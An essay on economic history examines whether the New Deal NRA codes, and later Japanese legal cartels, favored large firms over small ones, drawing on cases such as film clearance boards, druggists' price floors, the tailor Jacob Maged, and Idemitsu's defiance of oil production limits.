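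An independent movie theater often had to rent its films from a competitor, because the major studios made and distributed pictures and also owned many of the theaters. Cohen calls this arrangement oligarchic, if not monopolistic, and says the writing of the film code in 1933 was long and antagonistic and exposed the resentment inside Hollywood.

Roosevelt approved the film code on November 27, 1933. Affiliated and unaffiliated companies nominally had equal numbers of seats on its code authority, but the Darrow Board found only two real independents among its members. The code authority appointed local boards, whose work mattered more to small theaters from week to week.

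These boards dealt with "clearance," the time a theater had to wait to show a film after another theater had shown it, and "zoning," the area in which the wait applied. Downtown theaters paid more to show films first and wanted later theaters to wait. With a 60-day wait, a neighborhood theater could end up opening a film after most of its customers had seen it. But without a wait, fewer people would pay downtown prices, and the distributor would earn less from the first run. Both sides had a legitimate interest, so the length of the wait was a natural subject for a neutral board.

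On paper the boards favored independents. The Film Daily (1934) set out the seven seats on each one:

| Seats | Who filled them | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Distributors, one affiliated with theaters and one not | Yes |
| 2 | First-run theaters, one affiliated and one not | Yes |
| 2 | Later-run theaters, both unaffiliated | Yes |
| 1 | A person from outside the industry, approved by the NRA's Administrator | Only to break a tie |

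Unaffiliated firms therefore had four of the six regular votes. But ownership is a poor guide to how a member would vote on waiting times, because an independent first-run theater gains from a long wait just as an affiliated one does. If that theater sided with the two affiliated members and the independent distributor supported the small theaters, the vote could split three to three, and the outsider would decide. If the distributor instead voted to protect its income from first runs, the small theaters would lose four to two.

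The code authority could also influence the local boards through appointments. Its appointment form, printed in Motion Picture Daily (1934), stated that each member served "at the will of the Code Authority." An independent theater owner who voted against the major companies too often could in principle lose the seat. If the Darrow Board was right about who controlled the code authority, the authority's power to appoint and remove members would have mattered more than the balance of seats on each board.

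The argument for the system is that it gave small theaters a hearing. The boards' stated purpose was to prevent waits of unreasonable length or area, and the code, as printed in The Film Daily's *Grievance Boards Will Handle Exhibitor Complaints* (1933), recognized that such waits reduced the income of both later-run theaters and distributors. Before the code, a small theater had to bargain over its wait with a distributor that might own the theater down the street, so even a board that leaned toward the majors could have been an improvement. Testing this would require comparing waits in a sample of towns before and after the boards started work.

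### Block booking and the volume of complaints

Block booking, the sale of films only in bundles, was another common grievance. A theater that shows 100 features a year might want only 20 of the 50 that a distributor offers. If the distributor sells only the whole block, the theater has to pay for 30 films it doesn't want or go without the 20 it does. Showing the extra films would also fill dates that it could have given to small producers, so bundling can hurt both independent theaters and independent producers. A theater owned by the distributor suffers less, because its loss on a weak film is income for its parent company.

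Distributors could argue that bundles spread the risk of weak pictures and saved the cost of negotiating over every title. The code limited some forms of bundling without ending it. A distributor could not use its features to force a disproportionate number of short films on a theater. For example, a distributor that supplied 30 percent of a theater's features could not insist on supplying more than 30 percent of the theater's shorts.

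Other clauses, printed in Variety (1933), protected theaters from specific abuses. Distributors sent checkers to verify ticket receipts, and the code prohibited them from disclosing what they learned, except in disputes or official reports. This helped independent theaters whose supplier also owned a competitor. A distributor also could not transfer its assets to avoid delivering a film it had already licensed.

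The Darrow Board received more complaints about film than about any other code, probably in large part because of how the business was structured. A theater owner knew which competitor had shown a film first, and often knew that the same company had set the terms, whereas a steel buyer who disliked a price might not know whom to blame. The film code also promised independents seats and hearings, so they could compare their treatment with what they had been promised.

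There is fairly strong evidence that the majors controlled the film code, but weaker evidence of harm. Long waits and forced bundles clearly could hurt independents, but both practices existed before 1933, and some of the code's clauses restricted them.

### Ice: permission to build

Ice is heavy and melts, so each plant served a small area. A town might have one or two plants, and a newcomer competed mainly by building another. The National Recovery Administration's *Code of fair competition for ice industry* (1935), which Roosevelt had approved on October 3, 1933, made new plants subject to control. This blocked entry more directly than any pricing rule could, because a newcomer facing a price floor can still offer better service or wait for the floor to fall, while one without permission to build has no ice to sell.

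Before the ice code, Oklahoma required anyone making ice for sale to get a license, which the state could refuse if existing plants were meeting the community's needs. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, an established company sued a newcomer who had started building a plant in Oklahoma City without a license. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in 1932, reasoning that it encouraged monopoly by keeping people out of an ordinary business. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that a state could reasonably conclude that duplicate ice plants wasted capital and led to destructive competition.

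Brandeis's argument is also the best defense of the ice code. An ice plant has high fixed costs and can be used for little else, and by 1933 electric refrigerators were taking customers away. A second plant in a small town might have bankrupted both owners. But existing owners could make the same argument in a town where one plant was overcharging and customers needed a new one.

The ice code's entry rule harmed would-be entrants, since anyone refused permission to build could not compete. That does not mean large ice companies controlled the code or gained at the expense of small ones. The rule also protected the owner of a town's only small plant, perhaps from a large chain that wanted to move in. Records of the applications to build would settle the question by showing how many were refused and whether the objections came from chains or from single-plant owners.

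## Minimum prices in cleaning shops, drugstores and other small trades

According to Hannon, small businesses mainly complained that the codes' price floors stopped them from undercutting larger rivals. But associations representing about 50,000 small druggists lobbied the NRA for a price floor because larger stores were underselling them.

### What a floor does to an unknown brand

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a famous soap sells for 10 cents a bar and an unknown one for 8. Both sell, because shoppers trust the famous name and would pay about 2 cents more for it. The unknown soap costs 7 cents to make, and its maker sells 1,000 bars a week for a profit of $10. A code then sets a minimum price of 10 cents.

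Under the price floor, the small maker earns 3 cents a bar instead of 1, but shoppers can now get the famous soap for the same price. If the maker keeps 334 of its 1,000 weekly sales, it earns slightly more than before. If it keeps only 100, its weekly profit falls from $10 to $3. The floor hurts the small maker unless it keeps about a third of its sales, and customers who came for the low price have little reason to stay.

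This can happen even if the small firm's costs are no lower than its rival's. The famous soap might also cost 7 cents to make and earn a larger profit because of its reputation. Buyers want a discount for taking a chance on an unknown soap, and the minimum price prevents the small firm from offering one.

### The tailor who charged 35 cents

Jacob Maged, a 49-year-old immigrant from Poland, ran a tailoring and cleaning shop in Jersey City, New Jersey. A placard in his window offered to press a suit for 35 cents, but the code minimum was 40 cents. On April 20, 1934, a New Jersey court sentenced him to 30 days in jail and fined him $100.

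A cable in the New Zealand Herald's *Recovery Act* (1934) reported the tailor's defense without naming him. He had no helpers, and said he could support his family only by charging less than the big operators. The court expressed sympathy but insisted on enforcing the law. Because he employed nobody, the code's minimum wage did not raise his costs. Larger shops had to pay it, and could reasonably call that an unfair advantage. He may have accepted low pay for his own work, but he was not underpaying anyone else.

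Accounts differ on how long Maged spent in jail. Lane (2022), in *National Recovery Administration*, mentions the jail term and the fine but no early release. Deuce of Clubs' *Books of the Weak*, a web page of book excerpts, quotes Jim Powell's *FDR's Folly* as giving a jail term of three months. The historian Alonzo Hamby, quoted by Hannon, puts it at three days and says Maged apparently never paid the fine.

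The columnist George Will, drawing on New York Times reports from 1934, also says in *New Deal recovery pressed for market uniformity* that Maged served three days. The judge canceled the rest of the sentence and the fine, lectured Maged on cooperation, and promised to have Maged measure him for a new suit. Maged replaced his placard with a Blue Eagle.

Maged almost certainly spent three days in jail, not three months. Three months would have been three times his original sentence, and Will, who uses the case to attack the New Deal, had no motive to understate the time served. Will also attributes the 40-cent minimum to New Jersey's "tailors' code," written with the NRA. That may explain how a New Jersey court could jail Maged without the slow federal procedure that other violators faced.

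The case shows that a minimum price could deprive a small shop of the only advantage its owner believed he had, but not that most small cleaners opposed the minimum. In Florida, several cleaners and dyers asked a federal court to stop Samuel Bazemore from advertising lower prices. Time's *Talon's Slip* reported that the judge's decision "clipped the Eagle's talons," in the same week that General Johnson summoned more than 100 cleaners, pressers and dyers to Washington over alleged violations. Some cleaners wanted the minimum price enough to sue for it, whether or not they were larger than Bazemore, while many others were accused of ignoring the code.

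### Why small druggists wanted a floor

Small druggists mostly had the opposite problem from Maged. *Restriction of Retail Price Cutting with Emphasis on the Drug Industry* (Merrell, Grether and Kittelle 1936), a study written inside the NRA, illustrates the problem with a bottle of hair tonic with a printed price of $1.00. A small druggist paid a wholesaler about 67 cents for it, the manufacturer's wholesale list price. A large store bought it directly from the manufacturer at discounts of 15 percent and then 2 percent, and paid about 55½ cents.

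If the large store sold the tonic for 60 cents, it still made 4½ cents a bottle. A small druggist who matched that price lost almost 7 cents, and one who didn't could lose the customer. A branded tonic is the same in every store, so the druggist couldn't offer a better one. Large stores also used well-known brands as loss leaders, selling them at or below cost to bring in people who would then buy other things.

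The national chains had grown by cutting prices, but by 1933 newer cut-rate stores were undercutting them. Many of these stores were single shops or small local chains, so the dispute did not simply divide small firms from large ones. Small druggists called the ones in cheap premises with pine shelving "pine boards," but others had good fixtures and large prescription departments. One association of cut-rate druggists had about 75 stores in New York City.

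George Gales, the president of the Liggett drug chain, spoke in favor of price stabilization at the August 1933 hearing on the drug code, and most of the important national chains soon supported it openly. They had good reason to, since if every store sold a bottle of tonic at $1.00, a chain would make 44½ cents on it and a small druggist 33 cents. The main opponents were the cut-rate stores and the department stores, including Macy's, which claimed to undersell its competitors by 6 percent.

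The druggists' associations organized much of the lobbying. In the month or so after the draft code appeared in the newspapers, the NRA received 779 letters and telegrams about it, 719 of them in favor. Many telegrams had identical wording, and all those from one city misspelled the same word. The NRA also received form letters from consumers supporting the druggists, and when it acknowledged them, one man replied that he had never written to General Johnson in his life. This mail is no better a sample of small firms than the complaints to the Darrow Board, but it had an effect. Deputy Administrator A. D. Whiteside warned Johnson that refusing the druggists would bring "an avalanche of criticism."

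### What the retail and drug codes provided

Roosevelt approved the Retail Trade code on October 21, 1933, with a separate schedule for drugstores. Time's *Codes for Counters* said it affected more people than any other code, with a million stores and five million employees. Johnson told Roosevelt in a letter, printed in the National Recovery Administration's *Codes of Fair Competition* (1934), that retailers claimed tens of thousands of weak firms could not afford the new wage costs without protection from price cutting.

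The retail code declared loss leaders an unfair practice, partly because they drove out "the small merchant with little capital." A store could sell an item without profit, but not for less than it had paid or would now have to pay. The code provided for adding an allowance for labor later. It also let any store match a competitor's lawful price, and made exceptions for clearance sales, damaged goods and charity. The tobacco, book and grocery trades had their own clauses limiting sales at a loss.

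The druggists had asked for much more. Merrell and colleagues work out what several versions of the rule would have meant for the $1.00 hair tonic, and their figures for the cost of the goods give the rest:

| Version | Basis of the floor | Lowest lawful price |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal, August 1933 | Wholesale list price plus average overhead and a 5 percent profit | About $1.00 |
| Revised proposal, August 1933 | Printed price less 21 percent | 79 cents |
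| Approved code, October 1933 | Each store's own cost | About 55½ cents for a large store |
| Amendment, March 1934 | Wholesale list price, less any discount open to everyone buying a dozen | About 67 cents |

The department stores had proposed their own floor of cost plus 10 percent. For a large store this would have been about 61 cents, compared with 79 cents under the druggists' revised proposal. Time reported that the department stores called the druggists' version price-fixing and their own only a limit on losses. Each side wanted a floor that would restrain the rivals it feared without hurting its own business.

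The October rule helped small druggists very little. A large store could still sell the tonic at its own cost, and a small druggist who matched that price would lose 11 cents a bottle. The rule was also hard to enforce, because a store's costs were in its private invoices. John Dargavel of the National Association of Retail Druggists called the drug code "a disgrace for any government to try to put over." Two months later, Samuel Henry from the same association joined the Darrow Board, which attacked price-fixing even though the druggists he represented wanted more of it.

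The druggists kept pressing, and on March 29, 1934, the NRA approved a price floor at roughly the small druggist's cost. It held no public hearing and acted against the advice of four of its own advisory bodies. Large stores could no longer sell a branded tonic for less than their small competitors paid for it. But the floor guaranteed the small druggist no profit, and the NRA refused to add the markup the associations wanted. The NRA also exempted stores' own brands, which cut-rate stores liked to sell in place of famous ones.

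Small firms had real influence over this code, unlike in steel. The drugstore schedule provided four seats on the trade's national council, and other associations could join if the NRA agreed. Two seats went to Dargavel's association and one to the American Pharmaceutical Association, which had many of the same members. The fourth went to the Drug Institute, which admitted both chains and small druggists. Gales later took a seat for the chains.

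Small druggists' influence did not necessarily bring them more business. Merrell and colleagues found that the drug rule probably lowered more prices than it raised. Some manufacturers reduced their list prices so that the code would not make their products more expensive in the shops, and competition pulled many other prices down toward the minimum. Merrell and colleagues could not determine the net effect on small druggists because they had no figures for how much of each product those druggists sold.

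The price floor also covered fewer products than its wording suggested. In April 1934 the NRA told the druggists' code authority to publish the minimum prices, and allowed stores to match competitors' prices on anything not listed. The first list had about 800 products and the second about 1,000, while a wholesaler might stock 40,000. Both lists soon became obsolete as manufacturers changed their discounts. In September the NRA simplified the rule by ending the deduction for discounts, but compliance began to break down that fall, largely because of trouble in the courts.

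### From the codes to the laws of 1936 and 1937

Cleaners and druggists kept seeking protection after the codes failed. In 1935 New Jersey passed a law that extensively regulated the cleaning and dyeing trade, and several companies challenged it in federal court in *Kent Stores of New Jersey v. Wilentz* (Clark, 1936). Druggists also turned to state legislatures, and their main model was California's "fair trade" act. The act let a manufacturer set a minimum retail price by contract, and every retailer had to charge at least that price, including those that had not signed.

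By March 1936 drug groups had won similar laws in nine more states, including New York, Pennsylvania and Illinois. Connecticut instead copied the NRA's drug clause. The fair trade laws offered druggists more than the NRA had, because a manufacturer could set the minimum price high enough to include a profit for the store. If a manufacturer refused, druggists could threaten to stop promoting its products. In California, Merrell and colleagues found that contract prices on former loss leaders had risen, while prices in small drugstores seemed to have fallen slightly. Bargain hunters therefore paid more, and loyal customers of small stores may have paid a little less.

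The druggists also supported two bills in Congress, each aimed at a different part of the hair tonic problem. The first became the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which restricted suppliers from charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods where this could harm competition. A supplier could still defend a discount by showing that it reflected a real cost saving. The law could therefore narrow the 11-cent gap between what a chain and a small druggist paid, but it did not set a minimum retail price.

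The second bill became the Miller-Tydings Act of 1937, which exempted minimum-price contracts from federal antitrust law in states that allowed them. A manufacturer could then require both the chain and the small druggist to sell the tonic at $1.00. The chain would still make more on each bottle if it kept its wholesale discount, but it could no longer use it to undercut the druggist.

The Robinson-Patman Act was a gentler remedy than a price floor for small shops that competed on price, because they could still pass on savings from cheap premises or long hours. A price floor prevented this, which hurt cut-rate druggists and small firms like Maged's, whose customers came for the low price. It helped druggists whose larger rivals bought the same goods for less, provided customers would choose the smaller shop for its location or service once prices were closer. In a trade with both kinds of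 small firm, the floor could protect one drugstore at the expense of another nearby, and an established chain could benefit along with the protected store.

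## What later studies found about firm size under the codes

Judging whether the codes took business from small firms requires data on market shares, and the first systematic appraisals of the NRA came too early for good figures. The Brookings Institution's study, by Leverett Lyon and five colleagues, appeared in 1935, so it could not use that year's Census of Manufactures, which later economists have relied on. Roosevelt then sent Congress a second appraisal, the Committee of Industrial Analysis' *The National Recovery Administration* (1937). The Secretary of Commerce chaired the committee, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, but the members who prepared the report had no official ties to the government.

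Taylor and Klein cite the committee's count of about 130 kinds of trade-practice rule in the codes. Because the rules varied so much, any general conclusion about small firms was unlikely to hold.

Taylor and Klein also cite the historian Ellis Hawley (1966) and Weinstein's statistical work as evidence that the cartels succeeded at first. Economists since then have mostly studied whether the codes helped firms in an industry raise prices together. None of the main studies set out to measure whether small firms lost ground to large ones, but several include relevant evidence.

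### Low-cost firms and the breakdown of 1934

Contrary to the Darrow Board, the economist Barbara Alexander argued in *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries Under the National Recovery Administration* (1997) that where firms' costs differed widely, small, high-cost firms imposed codes on their more efficient competitors. She concluded from a case study of macaroni makers, a formal model and census data that unequal costs were a major reason compliance collapsed.

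As an invented example, suppose a code sets a price floor of 10 cents a pound for macaroni. An efficient plant can make a pound for 6 cents and an old one for 9, and each sells 1,000 pounds a week. If the efficient plant secretly cuts its price to 9½ cents and doubles its sales, its weekly profit rises from $40 to $70. If the old plant does the same, it earns half a cent on each of 2,000 pounds and its profit stays at $10, so only the efficient plant has a reason to cheat once it stops fearing punishment.

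Alexander's evidence supports the link between unequal costs and the breakdown. Her claim that small, high-cost firms controlled the codes is weaker, because she assumed it. She argues that progressive officials at the NRA let majorities of these firms impose codes, which the firms wrongly believed the NRA would enforce. This is plausible in a trade with one vote per firm, but the steel code's voting rules prevented it in steel.

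In oil, Harry Sinclair, a leader of the large companies, demanded a price floor. *Deconstructing the Monolith* (Taylor 2019) recounts how large producers, independents and labor disputed nearly every provision at the hearing in July 1933. General Johnson put representatives of each side on a committee and said he would "lock the door until they reached an agreement." They made little progress on quotas or price fixing, so he wrote the code himself. Sinclair objected that the higher wages would bankrupt the industry without a minimum price. Roosevelt agreed to set a base price for gasoline for a 90-day trial, and most of the industry then endorsed the code.

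Even if low-cost firms did most to break the codes, some of them may have been small. Pete Theodor, who owned a bakery in Washington, D.C., sold bread for five cents a loaf when the code price was six. Like Maged the tailor, he thought he could make a living at a price the code prohibited. A code official complained that competitors were losing business to him daily and were about to match his price. Theodor lost his Blue Eagle in November 1934 and sold the bakery before the NRA's lawyers began to investigate.

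### Profit margins in concentrated industries

An earlier paper by Alexander, *The Impact of the National Industrial Recovery Act on Cartel Formation* (1994), compared whole industries. A few large firms can usually reach an agreement more easily than hundreds of small ones, so profit margins should be visibly higher in industries above some level of concentration. Alexander looked for this level in the census figures for 1933, 1935 and 1937, measuring concentration by the combined share of each industry's four largest firms. She put it at 60 percent in 1933, found no such level in 1935, and put it at 38 percent in 1937.

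These percentages are the concentration levels at which margins start to rise, so the lower figure for 1937 does not mean that concentration fell. An industry whose top four firms held 50 percent of sales throughout would have been below the 1933 level and above the 1937 one.

If Alexander is right, the codes briefly let less concentrated industries collude as effectively as concentrated ones, and some of them could still collude afterward. That would have helped industries made up of smaller firms the most, since concentrated industries could already collude in 1933. Alexander's account does not establish which firms within each industry gained.

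Matthew Krepps disputed the result in *Another Look At The Impact Of The National Industrial Recovery Act* (1997). He found no shift when he used the same set of industries in every year. This is a serious objection, because a change in the mix of industries could move the threshold on its own. He also compared industries with and without codes, and the codes seemed to have no effect on margins. He attributed this to trade-practice rules that the NRA could not enforce.

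Only rules that were easy to enforce seemed to matter after the codes ended. Taylor reports that Krepps found industries whose codes had required open price filing had higher margins in 1937 than those without it. Taylor doubts that much can be learned about the codes from 1935 or 1937 figures, since the program ended in May 1935 and many industries had stopped complying a year earlier.

### Cement and macaroni plants

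Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth (2013), in *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration*, used records of individual cement plants from 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935. Cement is heavy, so a plant competes mainly with others nearby. Before the codes, a plant whose nearest neighbor had low costs tended to charge less, as it would if it feared being undercut. After the codes took effect, the neighbor's costs made no difference to the plant's price.

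The cement code could well have had this effect. It provided for dividing the available business among producers and required five days' notice of any price change. The code authority could also have a company's plans for new capacity disallowed.

Vickers and Ziebarth found similar signs of collusion in the macaroni industry. Prices responded less to changes in cost, varied less from plant to plant and stayed the same for longer. But the average gap between price and cost did not change.

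The narrower spread of prices could have hurt obscure brands or sheltered small plants with high costs, and the unchanged average margin doesn't show which happened. For example, suppose large plants and small plants each made half of all sales. If margins rose from 20 to 25 percent at the large plants and fell from 20 to 15 percent at the small ones, the average would still be 20 percent.

Collusion also has no fixed effect on market shares. Suppose an industry sells 1,000 tons a year, of which small firms make 100, and a code cuts the total to 800. If small firms still make 100 tons, their share rises from 10 to 12.5 percent. If they make only 60, it falls to 7.5 percent. Total output is the same in both cases, and the average price could be too. An economist with only those figures could detect the cartel but could not tell whether small firms had gained or lost from it.

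### Longer codes in industries with more firms

Some codes barely restrained competition. The code for yarn producers was two pages long and dealt only with labor, while the cement code was 24 pages long. In earlier work on manufacturing as a whole, Taylor could not allow for such differences and treated all the codes as if they had started in July 1933. The results suggested that the codes reduced output for at least the first eight months, even after accounting for higher wages.

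For his book, Taylor used monthly figures for separate industries and treated each code as starting when it was approved. He found that industries with longer codes were more likely to achieve cartel results, and that an existing trade association was an important predictor of success. After the Supreme Court struck down the codes, industries that had restrictive codes grew about twice as fast as those that had simple ones.

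In a sample of 15 industries, Taylor found that those with more firms had longer codes, the opposite of what would be expected if a few large firms had been behind the restrictive codes. With other features held constant, his estimate implies that an industry with 1,000 more firms had a code about 65 percent longer. Lumber, with 3,179 firms, had a 52-page code, while glass, with 18 firms, had a 12-page code. Taylor attributes this to larger groups needing more rules to satisfy all their competing interests.

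He also tested whether unequal costs mattered, as Alexander's argument would suggest. Cost differences had no clear effect on code length, but industries with larger differences were somewhat more likely to require price filing. High-cost firms might well have wanted to monitor competitors who could afford to cut prices. However, 15 industries are too few to separate five possible influences with much confidence.

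A long code negotiated by thousands of firms could still treat them unequally. The lumber code based each firm's quota on its highest output in any three years since 1924. A mill that had been busy in the 1920s got a generous quota even if it had since shrunk, while a mill that had grown recently got less than it could sell. If a firm was too new to have three years of figures, the code authority estimated its quota by comparing the firm with a similar established one. These rules favored older firms over growing ones, but firms of either kind could be large or small.

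### What the codes' short life makes undetectable

The codes were legally in force for less than two years, and they had even less time to change market shares. Half were approved after February 10, 1934, and Taylor dates the mass defections to March and April of that year. In his regressions, the codes' effects on output, prices and wages are weaker from April onward. About half the codes therefore had seven weeks or less before widespread violations began. The steel and lumber codes, which dated from August 1933, had only about seven months. The last code, for bowling and billiard equipment, was in force for only about eight weeks in 1935.

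The census was badly timed for studying such a short program because it came every two years and skipped 1934, the only full calendar year with codes. The 1935 figures combine about five months of weakly enforced codes with seven months of none. A small firm that closed in 1934 would be missing from those figures, and one that opened after the 1933 census and closed before 1935 would appear in neither census. Concentration data can have a similar gap. The Temporary National Economic Committee, a later federal inquiry, compiled figures for 1935 and 1937, but a comparison between those years starts when the codes were already ending.

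Many industries were also too small for statistics to be much help. According to a 1935 count that Taylor cites, 55 percent of the codes covered industries with fewer than 5,000 workers. The wire rod and tube die industry had 21 firms. If 10 percent of firms normally closed each year and the code raised this to 12 percent, the difference would be less than half a firm a year. In lumber, the same increase would mean about 64 extra closures a year. Economists could notice that many, but they would still have to sort them by firm size and separate the effects of the quotas from those of the minimum wage.

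Peter Scott and Ziebarth have examined which radio equipment plants survived the Depression. To isolate the effect of the codes, economists could compare closures among small and large plants in industries with long codes and in those with short ones. They could also compare bituminous coal, which had a code, with anthracite, which did not. However, the two kinds of coal came from different regions and had different customers, which could also explain any difference in closures.

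Entry is harder to study than closure because a company that decides not to build a plant doesn't appear in the census. The best place to look for new entrants after May 1935 would be the 32 industries whose codes had restricted new capacity. Taylor's finding that output recovered fastest where the codes had been most restrictive is equally consistent with new firms entering and with existing firms restarting idle machines.

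## Japan's legal cartels and the complaints of small and growing firms

The American codes ended too soon for anyone to see whether a cartel could entrench its largest members, but some of Japan's cartels lasted for many years. In 1955 eight steelmakers with blast furnaces began jointly setting the price they paid for scrap, and their agreement was renewed 13 times and lasted until 1972. Under such agreements, firms had time to grow or shrink relative to their rivals, and some complained.

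Both large and small firms complained. The oil refiner Idemitsu, which fought production limits in the 1960s, was a large company, while Lions Petroleum, which tried to import gasoline in the 1980s, owned eight filling stations. A fast-growing company of any size wants to sell more than a cartel allows, but a small firm may want a cartel because it might not survive a price war with bigger rivals.

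### Who approved the cartels and whom they could bind

By 1973 about 40 laws exempted some kind of cartel from Japan's Antimonopoly Act, according to Iyori (1973), in *Cartel and Concentration Trend in Japan*. Many of these laws covered cooperatives or regulated businesses such as railways and insurance. The main types open to manufacturers differed in who approved them and in whether the government could make outsiders obey:

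| Type | Who approved it | Could the government bind outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Recession cartel, under the 1953 amendment | Fair Trade Commission | No |
| Rationalization cartel, under the 1953 amendment | Fair Trade Commission | No |
| Small-business cartel, mainly under a 1957 act | Ministry in charge of the industry | Yes |
| Export cartel, under a 1952 act | Ministry in charge, though for some it only needed notice | In most cases |

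The ministries had to consult the Fair Trade Commission but did not need its agreement. Separate laws for a few industries, such as machinery and electronics, let a ministry propose a rationalization cartel itself and bind firms outside the cartel to its terms.

Ariga and Rieke (1964), in *The Antimonopoly Law of Japan and Its Enforcement*, explain that members of a recession cartel first had to try limiting output or sales, and could fix prices only if that failed. Membership had to be open and voluntary, and the terms could not discriminate unjustly. A rationalization cartel that divided up production also could not concentrate too much of it in one member. These safeguards resemble those in the American Recovery Act, except that a Japanese firm could legally stay out of a recession cartel and ignore it.

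In trades of small businesses, however, the government could order a firm outside the cartel to follow its limits, and could fine the firm or suspend its operations if it refused. The law also allowed officials to order outsiders to join, although by 1964 they had never done so. The strongest legal powers therefore protected associations of small firms, and could be used against a large or efficient newcomer as easily as against a tiny one.

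The number of exempt cartels rose from almost none in March 1952 to a peak of 1,079 in 1966. In March 1972 there were 976, and 776 of them (79.5 percent) were for small and medium-sized businesses. Iyori counts only 18 recession cartels in 1965 and 13 in 1972.

These figures are the simplest evidence against the idea that Japan's cartels mainly served big companies, but they count a barbers' agreement the same as a steelmakers'. The Fair Trade Commission studied 1,748 manufactured products in 1963, including those under informal production cuts, and found that cartels were more common in the bigger markets. Cartels affected about 19 percent of the products but 28 percent of the value of shipments. Among the 43 products with the largest sales, they affected 16, or 37 percent.

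Recession cartels also tended to have few members. Iyori lists 39 that the Commission approved between 1956 and 1972, and 26 of them had a dozen companies or fewer. There were exceptions, such as a 1965 agreement among 163 spinners of cotton and rayon yarn.

The legal definition of "small" was also broad. A manufacturer generally qualified if it had fewer than 300 workers or no more than 50 million yen in capital. A small-business cartel could therefore include a factory with 250 workers, which might easily dominate the ten-person workshops in the same association.

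MITI arranged other production cuts without a specific law behind them. Yoshikawa (1983), in *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*, dates the practice to 1952, when falling yarn prices led MITI to recommend that the major spinning mills limit their total output to 150,000 bales a month. It suggested a maximum for each mill and warned that it would reduce the raw cotton imports of any mill that exceeded it. All the mills complied, and prices soon stabilized. Iyori counts 33 of these recommended cuts in 1958, but only one in 1965 and none in 1972, after growing public criticism.

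### How past output became a quota

To cut output, Japan's six major steel companies set their quotas in July 1965 at 90 percent of what each had been producing between October 1964 and March 1965 (Miwa and Ramseyer 2002, *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*). Like the American lumber quotas, this formula treats a growing company worse than a stable one, even though every company makes the same percentage cut from its past output. That is partly why Sumitomo Metals, which had invested heavily in new equipment, defied its quota that November.

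In a hypothetical cartel, each mill must keep to 90 percent of last year's output. An established mill that made 900 tons last year and can make 1,000 is allowed 810 tons, or 81 percent of its capacity. A challenger that made 100 tons and has just doubled its capacity to 200 is allowed 90 tons, or only 45 percent of its capacity.

The two mills could instead divide the same 900 tons by capacity. The established mill would then get 750 tons and the challenger 150, and each would use 75 percent of its plant. This is better for the challenger, but it gives both mills a reason to add capacity before the next cut, because a mill that doesn't build loses part of its quota to one that does. If both double their plants, their quotas stay the same and more than 60 percent of the industry's capacity is idle. The largest companies can usually borrow more cheaply to build. Richard Caves and Masu Uekusa,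 cited in Porter and Sakakibara's *Competition in Japan* (2004), found that between 1956 and 1971 the largest class of Japanese firms paid a third less for debt than the smallest.

In the 1950s MITI used a capacity formula in cotton spinning, allocating foreign currency for raw cotton by the number of spindles each company had registered. The law also prohibited spinning on unregistered spindles. On paper, this protected established mills almost completely, since a newcomer could not legally spin or get currency to buy cotton abroad. But MITI never really enforced the ban, and Miwa and Ramseyer describe a thriving market in resold raw cotton that supplied hundreds of tiny unregistered spinners. By 1961 these firms made nearly 15 percent of the industry's output. They presumably paid more for cotton than the registered mills did, so the formula may have raised their costs, but it did not keep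 them out.

Cement makers used a proportional formula in three recession cartels, in 1975–76, 1977 and 1983. Okazaki, Onishi and Wakamori (2018), in *Excess Capacity and Effectiveness of Policy Interventions*, report that each company cut its output by 5 percent from a benchmark. Prices rose for a time, but the companies did not close surplus plants. The industry's capacity held steady or grew slightly until 1985, although companies were using less than 70 percent of it by the late 1970s.

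The cement figures fit two explanations. Companies may have kept plants open to protect their future quotas. Or, because the industry had too many plants, each owner may have been waiting for another to close first, since the survivors get the sales. Owners can wait like this for years even when they have no quotas to protect.

### Idemitsu and the oil production limits

The oil companies' production limits started in 1962, the year of the Petroleum Industry Act, which gave MITI power over new refineries and the right to review annual production plans. Idemitsu was expanding quickly at the time. According to its own timeline, it put the world's largest tanker into service in 1962, and in 1963 it built a refinery at Chiba and left the Petroleum Association, the industry's trade body.

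The timing suggests the reason. A company with a new refinery needed to sell more than before to pay for it, and the limits were designed to stop the industry as a whole from selling more. A quota based on the previous year's output would have made the new refinery worth very little.

The Courts of Japan have published the judgment in a later criminal case over oil production limits, with the companies' names removed. It covers a member's withdrawal in this period, almost certainly Idemitsu's, and then production limits run by MITI itself. If officials took over because the trade association could no longer hold its members together, Idemitsu's departure increased the government's involvement instead of ending it.

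The dispute was still unresolved in January 1966, when the Petroleum Association asked MITI to make Idemitsu comply with the production limits. According to Miwa and Ramseyer, MITI pleaded and negotiated but never threatened a penalty. By September it had abandoned the limits, and Idemitsu rejoined the association. The court's account also dates the end of the limits to 1966. It then describes the production limits of 1972, the standard for dividing them, and a problem involving another company.

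Idemitsu's case supports the claim that production limits burdened a growing firm, and its rivals clearly wanted official help against it. But Idemitsu was not a small firm, and it won. Estimating how much the limits reduced Idemitsu's sales would require comparing its sales from 1963 to 1966 with what the Chiba refinery could have supplied. The same kind of comparison would be needed for the smaller refiners that stayed in the association. These refiners may have welcomed the limits if Idemitsu's expansion threatened them more than it threatened the largest companies.

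### Lions Petroleum and the gasoline import law

Taiji Sato complained of being kept out. In the mid-1970s he bought a badly located filling station in Tokyo and decided he could survive only by charging 20 percent less than established stations. Within three months he was selling six times as much as his competitors, he said in Reason's *The Lion That Roared*. About ten years later his company, Lions Petroleum, owned eight stations and had 45 franchises.

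Sato could cut prices further if he could buy gasoline abroad. In November 1984 he signed a contract with a Singapore refiner for 3,000 kiloliters (nearly 19,000 barrels). The Petroleum Industry Act did not prohibit this, but MITI's policy was that only crude oil should be imported, for refining in Japan. The minister, Keijiro Murata, sent Sato written "advice" against the purchase, as Time reported in *Up Against a Miti Fortress*. Sato said that Murata also asked his bank not to lend him the money, and that he gave up when the loan fell through.

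The Los Angeles Times' *Battle Over Japan Rice Import Ban* reports that Sato tried and failed three times to import gasoline in 1985. He said he approached the same Singapore company again, then state oil companies in the Philippines and China. According to Sato, the Philippine ambassador asked him to cancel because the deal might jeopardize a $600 million loan from Japan. Sato put his total losses at $1 million.

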